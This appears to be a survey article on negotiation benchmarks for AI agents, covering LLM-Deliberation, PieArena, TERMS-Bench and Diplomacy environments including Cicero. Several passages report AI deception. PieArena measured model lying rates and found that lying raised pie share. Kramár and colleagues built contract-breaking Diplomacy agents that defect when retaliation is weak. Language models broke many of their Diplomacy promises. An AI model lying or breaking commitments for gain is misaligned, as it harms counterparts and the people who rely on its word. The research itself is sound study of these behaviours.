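# Benchmarks for multi-party negotiation with binding commitments

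## What binding commitments to single actions change in a negotiation

In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests decide together what each will do or receive. Researchers who study negotiation by computer use benchmarks, which are standard bargaining tasks with fixed rules and scoring, to compare search algorithms, trained programs and, in recent years, language models that write their own offers and messages. Most of these tasks end in a single deal. In a smaller group of tasks, several parties commit to particular actions one at a time. No party can take back a commitment, and each new commitment changes what the other parties can still obtain.

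An offer is a proposal that another party may accept or refuse, and it has no effect until accepted. A promise is a statement about what the speaker will do, which the speaker can still break. A commitment is a party's undertaking to carry out a particular action. It is binding if the rules make it impossible to withdraw or break after acceptance. For example, a government that says it will cut its fishing catch has made a promise. It makes a binding commitment if its fishing licences lapse automatically when it signs. A final settlement decides every issue at once and ends the talks.

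In outcome-level negotiation, the parties bargain over a complete settlement, and no offer binds them until they accept all of it. In action-level negotiation, they agree on single actions one after another, and each agreement changes the situation for later talks. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) define the action-level setting most exactly in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, though they tested planning and learning algorithms on it, not language models. Their games keep a commitment state, which records the actions each party has committed to. Deals can add entries to this record, but nothing can remove them. The parties receive payoffs only at the end, based on the final record.

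The annual UN climate conferences roughly show how stepwise agreement works in practice, and Benac and colleagues used COP30, held in Belém in 2025, as a template. The International Institute for Environment and Development's handbook for new delegates, *Becoming a UNFCCC delegate* (2026), puts the agenda at around 100 items, with at most six formal meetings at once. Much of the work therefore happens in contact groups on single agenda items, smaller informal consultations and closed bilateral meetings. In the second week at Belém, the Brazilian presidency was consulting on many questions while technical negotiations continued on others, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 17 November 2025* (2025). When delegates finish one paragraph of a draft, the chair can mark it "agreed ad ref", which closes it to further negotiation even if the surrounding paragraphs are still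 in dispute.

The comparison is loose, however, because formal adoption requires consensus and usually waits for the closing plenary, so a finished paragraph does not yet bind any country. The conferences are better evidence that partial agreements can survive when the overall deal fails. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the overall "Antalya pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Countries still agreed on 36 separate agenda items, by the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, although Carbon Brief judged some of these outcomes fairly limited or procedural.

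### Three parties and one shared goal

A small invented example shows how a sequence of binding commitments can affect the parties. A, B and C would each gain 12 from a flood barrier that crosses the land of all three. The barrier needs one action from each party, and each action costs the party that performs it 4. The goal is all-or-nothing, meaning that the parties gain nothing from the barrier unless every required action is in place, because two sections out of three keep out no water. If all three act, each ends with 12 − 4 = 8, for a total of 24.

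A and B commit first. C then makes B a last offer to build its section only if B also takes a second action, such as granting C a right of way, which lowers B's payoff by 6 and raises C's by 5. B accepts because it has already committed to its own section, so it would end up with −4 if it refused, compared with 12 − 4 − 6 = 2 if it accepts.

| Final position | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
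| C stays out | −4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| C joins with no extra demand | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| C joins and B takes the second action | 8 | 2 | 13 | 23 |

This negotiation achieved 23 of a possible 24 points, or 96 per cent. The missing point is the difference between B's loss from the right of way and C's gain from it. But B is 6 points worse off, and C 5 points better off, than if C had committed before it could make its demand. A scorer who looks only at the total, or only at whether the three parties reached agreement, will miss this shift from B to C.

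B has reason to accept C's demand only because it comes with the last offer. C gains 8 by joining, so if B could refuse and the talks went on, C would have good reason to drop the demand and join anyway. Whether the talks can go on depends on the protocol, the rules on who may propose, to whom, what an offer may contain and how acceptance works. Benac and colleagues use take-it-or-leave-it offers between two parties and a fixed number of turns, so somebody always makes the last offer. With open-ended haggling, C's threat might well not be credible.

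### Order, partners and exposure

The order of commitments determines which parties can still withhold theirs. If C had committed alongside A, with B left for last, C would have had no leverage over B, and B would have joined and received its 8. Each party therefore has some reason to wait. C gets 13 by waiting and 8 by committing early. If everyone waits too long, the turns run out and there is no barrier.

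In a series of two-party deals, B also has to choose whom to approach. If B makes an early deal with A, C remains outside it and gets to decide last. An early deal with C, one section each, leaves A outside, but A has nothing extra to ask for in this example. C may refuse that early deal if it expects to do better by holding out. Benac and colleagues, who have worked with professional frontline negotiators, treat the choice and order of partners as part of strategy, alongside the terms of the final agreement.

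A party is exposed when it has committed and others have not. Exposure does not explain all of B's loss. If B had held back its own section until the last turn, and C had then proposed both remaining sections plus the right of way, B would compare 2 with 0 instead of with −4. It would still accept, so making the last offer is enough to get C its 5 points.

B's earlier commitment lets C demand more from it. An uncommitted B will bear an extra cost of up to 8 to get the barrier, while a committed B will bear up to 12. If the cost of the right of way rises from 6 to 10, an uncommitted B refuses, since its payoff would be 12 − 4 − 10 = −2, compared with 0 for no deal. C foresees the refusal and asks only for the plain deal. A committed B accepts on the last turn because −2 is better than the −4 it would get by refusing, but it ends up worse off than if it had never joined the negotiation.

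The type of goal also matters. A linear goal yields value in proportion to the share of its required actions that have been committed, as a tree-planting scheme might. In a linear version of the example, each party would receive 8 once two of the three actions were committed. B would then have 8 − 4 = 4 before C joined, so it would reject the original demand, which would leave it with 2.

Before B commits, it needs to know the continuation value of the resulting commitment state, which is the final payoff it can expect given how everyone will play the rest of the negotiation. In the original example, just after A and B have committed, B would have −4 if the game stopped there and 8 if C joined without conditions. Because C holds the last offer, the correct value is 2. These figures differ only in their assumptions about later play, since the commitments made so far are the same. At a continuation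 value of 2, committing is still worthwhile for B. With the costlier right of way, the value falls to −2, and B should not commit unless C commits in the same deal.

Anyone can solve a game this small by working backwards from the last turn. Benac and colleagues could not calculate an exact solution even for ten parties with five possible actions each. A negotiator in a game of that size has to estimate the continuation value with a simple rule, called a value approximation.

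### One by one or as a package

The question of whether to settle issues separately or together is much older than these benchmarks. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011) analysed it for two parties who divide several "pies" that shrink each round, taking turns to make offers before a deadline. In a package deal, every offer covers all the issues, and the other side accepts or rejects it as a whole. In the simultaneous procedure, the parties bargain over separate groups of issues at the same time but independently. In the sequential procedure, they take the groups one after another. Fatima and colleagues proved that, in this model, the package deal is at least as good for each party as either alternative. It also always reaches a Pareto optimal result, meaning that neither party could do better without the other doing worse, whereas the other two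 procedures may not.

The advantage comes from trading across issues, as one of their examples shows. There are three pies and two rounds, and every pie halves in size after the first round. The first mover values the pies at 1, 2 and 3, and the responder values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. By refusing everything in the first round, the responder could claim all three half-size pies in the second, worth 0.875 to it, so it accepts no less than that in the first. If the parties bargain over the third pie separately from the other two, they split it evenly, although the first mover values it twelve times as highly as the responder does. The first mover ends with 3.75 and the responder with 0.875. In a package deal, the first mover gives the responder 0.875 of the first pie and keeps everything else, for 5.125. The responder still gets 0.875, so the first mover gets the whole gain from packaging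 here.

Settling the groups in sequence gives even worse results in this model, because the later pies have shrunk by the time the parties reach them. Results can differ under other assumptions. Fatima and colleagues cite Bac and Raff, who found that settling issues in sequence can be better, under certain conditions, when one party is unsure how impatient the other is. They also cite Busch and Horstmann, who found that the parties may disagree about which agenda is best.

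These results carry over only partly to binding commitments. In the sequential procedure of Fatima and colleagues, each party receives its share of an issue as soon as both parties settle it, so neither gives something up now for a benefit that depends on a later agreement. The builders of the flood barrier do, and they may never get that benefit if the later agreement fails. The comparison of procedures leaves out this risk of piecemeal agreement.

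### When costs come before benefits

Economists call this risk the hold-up problem. Che and Sákovics define it in *The Hold-up Problem* as arising when a trading partner can later take part of the return on an investment specific to their relationship. For example, if a supplier builds a machine to make parts for a single customer, the customer can demand a lower price once the supplier has paid for the machine. Watson and Wignall trace the first descriptions to Klein, Crawford and Alchian in 1978 and to Williamson in 1975 and 1977.

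The usual worry is that worthwhile investments never happen. In the earlier example, the right of way costs B 10. If B must commit before C or not at all, B expects C to demand extra afterwards, which would leave B with −2, so B stays out. A sees that the barrier will fail and stays out too, and all three get 0 instead of 8 each. C would gladly promise in advance to ask for nothing extra, but B cannot rely on that promise because C would gain 5 by breaking it. If the rules enforce the promise, B can safely commit and all three get 8, so C benefits from giving up some of its freedom.

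Che and Sákovics showed in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* that hold-up need not lead parties to invest too little if they are patient enough and can keep investing until they agree on terms. This result is less likely to hold in a game with a fixed last turn.

A commitment can be enforced by penalising anyone who breaks it or by having the environment carry out the agreed action. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach and makes each commitment conditional on everyone else's. In its games, every agent announces an intended action, sees all the announcements and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment executes the plan if all agents commit; otherwise, each agent acts as it likes. The paper analyses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other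 does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise to cooperate is not credible there, and a player who commits alone can be exploited. The paper proves that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when commitments are conditional, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone.

Under such a rule, nobody has to commit before the others. At the flood barrier, A's and B's commitments would have lapsed if C had stayed out, so B would have compared C's last offer with 0. C could still have obtained the right of way if it cost B 6, but not if it cost B 10.

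## Why most negotiation benchmarks score only the final deal

In most negotiation benchmarks, no party owes anything until the parties have settled every term, so nobody runs the risk that B ran at the flood barrier. Researchers usually score the final deal and little else. One example is LLM-Deliberation, a benchmark for language models that Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted from a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation (*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, 2023; presented at NeurIPS 2024).

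### Six parties and one final proposal

In one version of the game, the company Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It has to win over the culture ministry, which would pay a grant, and also neighbouring cities, an environmental group, the city's governor and a workers' union. A language model plays each of the six parties. They negotiate over the size of the grant, the location of the buildings, environmental protection, compensation for the neighbouring cities and the share of jobs for union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals (4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4).

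Each party has a secret table of points for every option, adding up to 100 for its ideal deal, and a threshold below which it should refuse. For example, Eventix gets 35 points for a grant of £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion, 20 for £1 billion and none if there is no grant. A party's score for a deal is the sum of its points for the five chosen options. A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which both have a veto. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six parties.

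Eventix opens by proposing the deal it most prefers. The parties then take 24 turns, four each, in random order. On its turn, a model sees the six most recent messages and either supports an earlier deal or proposes another. After the last turn, Eventix makes a final proposal. A program adds up the points and compares them with the thresholds, without a vote by the models. If the deal passes, every party gets its points. Otherwise, each normally gets a score equal to its threshold.

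The table below shows how three possible final proposals score on the published score sheets. All three include a £1.5 billion grant, a mix of onshore and offshore building, and equal numbers of union and other jobs. For example, Eventix's 64 points for Deal 1 consist of 29 for the grant, 8 for location, 7 for the environment, 10 for compensation and 10 for jobs.

| Party | Threshold | Deal 1: preserve wildlife, pay cities £200m | Deal 2: improve environment, pay cities £200m | Deal 3: improve environment, pay cities £100m |
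|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix (veto) | 55 | 64 | 57 | 62 |
| Ministry (veto) | 65 | 76 | 81 | 78 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 48 | 48 | 33 |
| Environmental group | 50 | 47 | 77 | 77 |
| Governor | 30 | 62 | 54 | 57 |
| Workers' union | 50 | 71 | 71 | 73 |
| Parties satisfied | | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Deal 1 passes even though the environmental group gets three points less than it would have without a deal. Deals 2 and 3 both count as unanimous agreements, although the cities get 15 points less in Deal 3. The two deals also count equally toward the main measure, the agreement rate, which here is the share of games in which the final proposal passes.

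Abdelnabi and colleagues also record whether Eventix ever proposed a passing deal during the talks, how often a model proposed a deal below its own threshold, and how the parties' points changed from one proposal to the next. But proposals in this game aren't binding, so these figures describe what the models suggested rather than what they committed to.

The original results are now out of date. GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of games and a unanimous one in 33 per cent, against 20 and 8 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's agreement rate fell to 30 per cent when the researchers raised the thresholds until only 17 deals could pass, and to 27 per cent when they instructed Eventix to be greedy. The rate also depended heavily on the prompt, rising from 45 to 81 per cent when the researchers removed an instruction to calculate the scores of earlier deals.

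### Why researchers stop at the outcome

Many benchmarks score only the final deal partly because of the bargaining model they inherited, which Benac and colleagues trace to the alternating-offers model that economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer in the next round. Each round, the pie shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous value. Suppose whoever proposes can expect a share x. A party that refuses will propose next and get x of a smaller pie, worth δx today. The current proposer therefore offers δx and keeps x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). If the pie loses a tenth of its value each round, δ is 0.9, and the proposer keeps about 0.53.

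After a refusal, the parties face the same game again with their roles swapped and a smaller pie, and they have no partial agreement to score. Benac and colleagues name several later benchmarks that also evaluate bargaining over a final outcome, including the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which has mostly used alternating offers, and the dialogue tasks Deal or No Deal and CraigslistBargain.

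Outcome scoring is also exact and easy to automate if the payoffs come from a table. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) separates binding offers from chat messages so that a program can calculate payoffs without human annotators or a second language model. The resulting numbers are easy to compare. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) tests models against each other in every ordered pairing and mainly reports acceptance rates, payoffs and win rates, along with the number of rounds.

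Agreement rates cannot show at which turn the parties missed a workable deal. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) compares ways of estimating what the other parties want in a six-party negotiation, with 500 runs for each method. All six parties agreed in 37 per cent of runs with a plain language model and in 62 per cent with the best method. Yet at least one valid deal was proposed in 97 and 98 per cent of runs respectively. The methods hardly differed in finding a workable deal, but differed a lot in getting every party to adopt it.

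Individual turns are harder to score than the final deal because there is no agreed right move to compare them with. The same concession may be sensible with a patient partner and wasteful with one in a hurry. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls negotiation "semi-verifiable", meaning that anyone can check whether the parties reached a deal, but not whether the reasoning and messages that led to it were good.

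In principle, continuation value can be used to score individual moves, since a good move leaves a party with better prospects than the alternatives would. But Benac and colleagues could calculate it exactly only in small games, because the number of possible commitment states grows so fast. Ten parties with one possible action each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and with five actions each they have 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. The calculation also requires assumptions about later play that are hard to justify when the other parties are language models or people.

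When parties make commitments in free text, someone also has to work out what they have agreed. In *Agreement Tracking for Multi-Issue Negotiation Dialogues*, Mannekote, Dorr and Boyer (2023) tried to track agreements turn by turn in negotiations between an employer and a job candidate. In one dialogue, the employer offers a 20 per cent pension in return for a ten-hour day. The candidate declines and asks for eight hours and a 10 per cent pension, so both issues remain unsettled even though both parties have named terms for them.

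The researchers gave a rule-based tracker the correct label for every offer, acceptance and refusal, along with the terms, and it still got the full set of agreements right only half the time, though its rules were crude. The best of the study's trained models reached 56 per cent. That model was tiny by today's standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could do, but they help explain why designers prefer offers in a fixed format.

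### What a reproduction study found

A final score is useful for comparing models only if it means the same thing for each one. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, tested this by rerunning LLM-Deliberation with a wider range of models. They found that the original game was nearly solved. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached a passing deal in 95 per cent of games, although it reached unanimity in only 55 per cent.

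The order of the models changed from game to game, as these agreement rates show.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, so a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and several of these gaps could be due to chance. The gap on Game 3 is too large to be chance. Mistral-Small, which had looked better than GPT-4o mini on the original game, failed Game 3 every time.

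The prompt also affects how often models reach a deal. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four optional reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini's agreement rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80 and 95. The original study chose the prompt that worked best for GPT-4 and used it for the other models, so some of GPT-4's lead may be due to the prompt.

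Errors in the code also affected the scores. If Eventix's final proposal was unreadable, the program substituted its last readable one, which inflated the agreement rate. The program also lowered Eventix's threshold by 10 points. Most of the apparent leaks of secret scores in the reruns happened because models left out a formatting tag and the program then showed their private notes to everyone. The games were also less varied than they seemed, since all five were about construction projects, as were ten more that the researchers generated with the original prompt.

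They also wrote a simple script as a baseline. Each party in turn takes an earlier deal and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal meets its own threshold. The script involves no persuasion and no guessing at what other parties want. In the original game, it reached a passing deal 63 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4, and a unanimous deal 47 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4. In Game 1, it reached a passing deal 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-4, and a unanimous deal 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. A good agreement rate in these games is therefore weak evidence of negotiating skill.

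### GPT-5 against business students

Researchers can learn more from the final deal by measuring how much each party gains from it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with two-party scenarios from business-school negotiation courses. The parties exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. Each has a private payoff function and a walk-away value, which is the payoff it can get if the talks fail. Its surplus is its payoff from the deal minus that value, and the two surpluses together make up the pie. If a seller's walk-away price is 80 and a buyer's is 100, a sale at 92 gives the seller 12 and the buyer 8, or 60 and 40 per cent of a pie of 20.

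GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, negotiated with students at the end of their course. In a property sale where only the price was open, it averaged 60.3 per cent of the value being divided over 68 sessions. It did significantly better than the students both on its own and with extra prompts that helped it track the talks and plan. In a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 used those extra prompts and took 46.2 per cent over 40 sessions. The students, who had just been coached for this type of negotiation, had a small lead that was not statistically significant, though a modest advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected in 40 sessions.

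PieArena also includes self-play, in which copies of one model negotiate with each other. In another job negotiation, 23 pairs of students had averaged 87 per cent of the largest possible pie. GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent without the extra prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80 per cent.

PieArena ranks 13 models through cross-play, in which different models negotiate with each other. Every model played each opponent six times in each role, in three scenarios. Zhu, Cui and colleagues estimated each model's skill from its pie shares, correcting for who spoke first and for roles that are easier to play. This avoids some of LLM-Deliberation's weaknesses, because a model gets credit for the size of its gain and not only for closing a deal.

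Besides ranking the models, the researchers measure their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid final output only 68.3 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it added commentary to an otherwise correct answer. Language-model judges put the share of lies at about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 11 per cent for Grok 4. Such averages can indicate a weakness, but they do not show which offer or concession reduced a model's share.

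### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain, one may do badly because it made mistakes or because its opponent was stubborn. Zhang and colleagues address this in TERMS-Bench by making the opponent a program. According to the TERMS-Bench project page, a buyer and a seller bargain over one price for at most ten rounds. The program has a hidden price limit, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed probabilities then determine whether it accepts, walks away or makes a counter-offer. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but does not influence them.

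Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language-model agents through the same 1,800 episodes. In a third of these, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal. For the rest, they measured how often the agent reached a deal and what share of the available surplus it captured, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Agreement rate when a deal was possible | Share of surplus captured |
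|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Simple script | 99.9% | 38.7% |

When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached one at least 95 per cent of the time, so the agreement rate barely distinguishes them. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed almost every possible deal but kept little more than half the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept over two-thirds. The script, which moves 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer, closed just as many deals as Doubao.

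Because Zhang and colleagues know the program's rules, they can also calculate the best possible play against it and investigate why an agent falls short. They replay the episodes and give the agent extra information. In one version, it receives the correct probabilities for the program's hidden traits, given the moves so far. Any improvement shows how much it was losing through poor inference. In another version, it learns the traits outright, and the further improvement shows the effect of the remaining uncertainty. Any gap left comes from failing to act well on the facts.

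Poor use of what it knew accounted for 98 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's gap. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 18 per cent of its gap to poor inference, 53 per cent to uncertainty and 29 per cent to poor use of what it knew. Claude Opus 4.7 lost only 1 per cent of its gap to poor inference. Once it knew the hidden traits, it did slightly better than the calculated best play, which is possible because the calculation is approximate. The two Claude models captured similar shares of the surplus but had different weaknesses. In another test, all 13 models captured less when the program's messages contained real clues to its stance than when it gave few clues.

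TERMS-Bench thus diagnoses steps within a negotiation, but it covers only two parties and one price. An offer doesn't oblige anyone to trade until it is accepted, though it does limit what the same party can offer later, because the rules forbid going back on a concession. An extended version links 50 purchases through a shared cash balance, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of its four sessions. The agent still bargains with one supplier at a time, and the environment picks the supplier, so the agent never decides whom to approach first.

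### When the payoff is enough

The best defence of outcome scoring is that it measures the payoff, which is what the represented party cares about. Someone who sends an agent to sell a house wants a good price and may not care how the agent got it. A score for individual steps depends on the evaluator's theory of good negotiation and may penalise an unusual move that works.

Scoring only the final deal is defensible for ranking agents under fixed conditions, meaning the same games, opponents and prompts, and enough runs to average out luck. TERMS-Bench comes close to meeting these conditions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its invented prices with ones based on Amazon products, the order of eleven models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The rankings in LLM-Deliberation changed with the game, so a user would have to know which game resembles the intended task.

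The payoff also has to include everything the represented party values. In PieArena, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the pie, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. A firm that buys from the same supplier every year might well consider its own model's lies harmful, but the pie share includes only the gain.

The defence fails when the goal is to find errors. In the flood barrier example with the more expensive right of way, B's mistake was committing before C did, not accepting C's last offer, and the final score does not show this. This matters less when offers are not binding, because an agent whose bad offer is refused may lose only a turn and give away some information. A bad commitment stays in the commitment state until the end, and other parties' later moves make its effect larger or smaller. Running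 thousands more games gives a more precise estimate of an agent's average loss but does not identify the move that caused it.

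## Diplomacy and RICE-N: early environments where agreements restrict later moves

Diplomacy, a board game, and RICE-N, a simulator of the world's climate and economy, are two of the environments that predate the recent benchmarks. In both, the parties negotiate over single actions before every move, and an agreement can rule out moves that a party could otherwise make. The software makes agreements impossible to break in some versions, while in others a party can break its word and risk retaliation.

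### Promises in the standard game

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. The number of centres a player holds also limits how many armies and fleets they can keep. Each turn, the players talk and then submit orders for all their units at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. If two equally strong units try to enter the same province, neither gets in. Most players start with only three units, so they often need a neighbour's support to make progress.

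Promises made during talks in Diplomacy are not binding commitments, because nothing players say there restricts their orders. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which England offers to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, and Germany agrees to go there. Germany can still order an attack on England in Norway, and England learns of it only after submitting its own orders.

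### Deals that the software carries out

BANDANA is a software framework in which programs play Diplomacy and negotiate through formal proposals. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) used it for a Diplomacy league from 2017. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes the rules from an entrant's point of view. A deal can contain two kinds of clause. An order commitment names a year, a season and an order, such as French support for a move from Vienna to Galicia in spring 1903. A demilitarised zone names a year, a season, a list of powers and the provinces they must stay out of.

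Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of their programs. The organisers gave everyone the same tactical module, D-Brane, which chose the orders and always obeyed the deals. Once France had agreed to move a unit from Belgium to Holland, it could not make another deal to move that unit to Picardy, which limited what it could offer other players that season.

Tan's program, Agent Madoff, accepts a request for support with a probability calculated from a weighted sum. Half the weight is on how much Madoff needs the unit for its own plans, and the other half is on how friendly and how strong the other powers are. The first half adds nothing to the probability if the unit would otherwise support one of Madoff's own moves, and 0.25 if the unit would only hold its position. The rule accounts for what the unit would do this turn but not for how the commitment will affect later talks, so it is at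 best a crude substitute for continuation value.

Agent Madoff came second in 2017, behind a program called Frigate, according to the results on IIIA-CSIC's *BANDANA* page. The 2018 challenge had no winner, and Frigate's designers won in 2019. These rankings don't measure the effect of enforcement, because deals were enforced for every entrant.

### Contracts that agents keep or break

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, compared agents that always keep agreements with agents that can break them. The agents were neural networks, but not language models, and they learned first from human games and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Pairs of agents negotiated contracts that limited what both could do on the next turn.

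The researchers tried two protocols. In Mutual Proposal, the only possible contract between two agents was a peace agreement, which took effect if both proposed it. Neither side could then move into a province the other occupied or a supply centre the other owned, or help anyone else to do so. In Propose-Choose, an agent could offer each of the other players a contract that specified every order for both sides. Each agent then chose one of the contracts it had offered or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides chose it.

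To judge a contract, an agent simulated the next turn with and without it. It then looked for a contract that gave both sides a good gain over having none. The agents kept their contracts because their own code gave every forbidden action a probability of zero. The game itself would have accepted any legal order, including one that broke a contract.

Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each mix of agents. Under Propose-Choose, agents that could make contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. Under Mutual Proposal, they won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could make contracts. Since both groups chose their moves in the same way, this is good evidence that the agreements themselves were valuable.

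Later experiments included agents that could break contracts. The simplest ignored every contract after agreeing to it. A more sophisticated agent, the Conditional Deviator, assumed its partner would obey the contract and looked for its own best move in response. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Retaliation removed most of this advantage. One type of defensive agent refused all further contracts with anyone who had broken one. Another, the Sanctioning Agent, chose the move that maximized its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20 per cent chance and the offender 25 per cent, while another gives them 17 and 15. The agent picks the second move, which scores +2 instead of −5, lowering its own chance by 3 percentage points to lower the offender's by 10. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered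 Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

Kramár and colleagues also tuned a deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept its contracts until the gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. Under Mutual Proposal, it honoured 99.8 per cent of its contracts and won only 1.7 per cent more often than the Sanctioning Agents. In the games where it broke a contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, and those games lasted an average of 101 turns.

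That record looks almost the same as binding commitment, but the deviator kept its word only while it gained nothing by breaking it. The threat of punishment may not last, because retaliating hurts the agent that does it. Sanctioning Agents had some incentive to stop punishing, so the arrangement was only close to stable.

These contracts also expose the parties less than the flood barrier did. They bind both sides at once, so neither has to commit first and hope the other follows, and they expire after one turn. A player's position on the board carries over, though, and can leave them vulnerable for the rest of the game.

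### Cicero's promises

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a planning program and negotiated with people in ordinary English. It planned its moves first, and the language model then wrote messages to fit them. Its promises were therefore supposed to match its plan at the time, but nothing made Cicero keep them if the plan changed. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, but these results don't measure whether it kept its promises.

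Wongkamjan and colleagues checked whether players kept their promises in 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they would face a computer. A parser turned messages into formal statements of intended moves, which the researchers compared with the orders that followed. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said it would make a move but did not order it.

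By this measure, Cicero broke its word in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people (53 of 6,960). People did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another (35 of 2,276) and 1.2 per cent of their messages to Cicero. Yet people suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people.

The detector was not very reliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51 per cent of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71 per cent of the real ones. It could not detect a player who agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed it. Cicero probably broke fewer specific promises than people did, but these counts are too small and noisy to show by how much.

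### Language models in the full game

Cicero depended on special training with human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a harness, a program that lets ordinary language models play the game without such training. The harness describes the board in text and lists the legal orders. In the standard test, a model plays France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Players exchange three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and games end by the in-game year 1925.

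The score is the number of years survived since 1900 plus the number of supply centres held, with a bonus for an early win. A model that survives to 1925 with ten centres gets 35 points. Average scores in Duffy and colleagues' 2025 preprint ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced those in the test.

This score does not include promises, so they were analysed separately in eight games for each of four models. GPT-4o identified France's promises and sorted them into four types. When there were several candidates, only the one it was most confident about counted. A second copy of GPT-4o then checked each promise against the next set of orders. Overall, the share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The table shows the share broken for each type.

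| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi K2 made more promises of joint attacks than the other models, and every model often broke that kind of promise. But if Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48 per cent of them, so the mix explains little of the gap between the two models' rates of broken promises.

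Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. Some of the broken promises may instead be mistakes. The judge counted a failure to act as a breach, and the models often wrote invalid support orders, which the harness replaced with orders to hold. The judge could therefore record a breach when a model had meant to help an ally but wrote the order incorrectly. This would affect promises of support much more than promises to stay away, which a model can keep by doing nothing.

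The judging is also uncertain. In a check of 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Since all three were the same model, they could share the same errors. These promise-breaking rates can't be compared with Cicero's, because Duffy and colleagues calculate rates per promise and Wongkamjan and colleagues calculate them per message. CT-Bench, a more recent benchmark, tests promise-breaking by language models under more controlled conditions.

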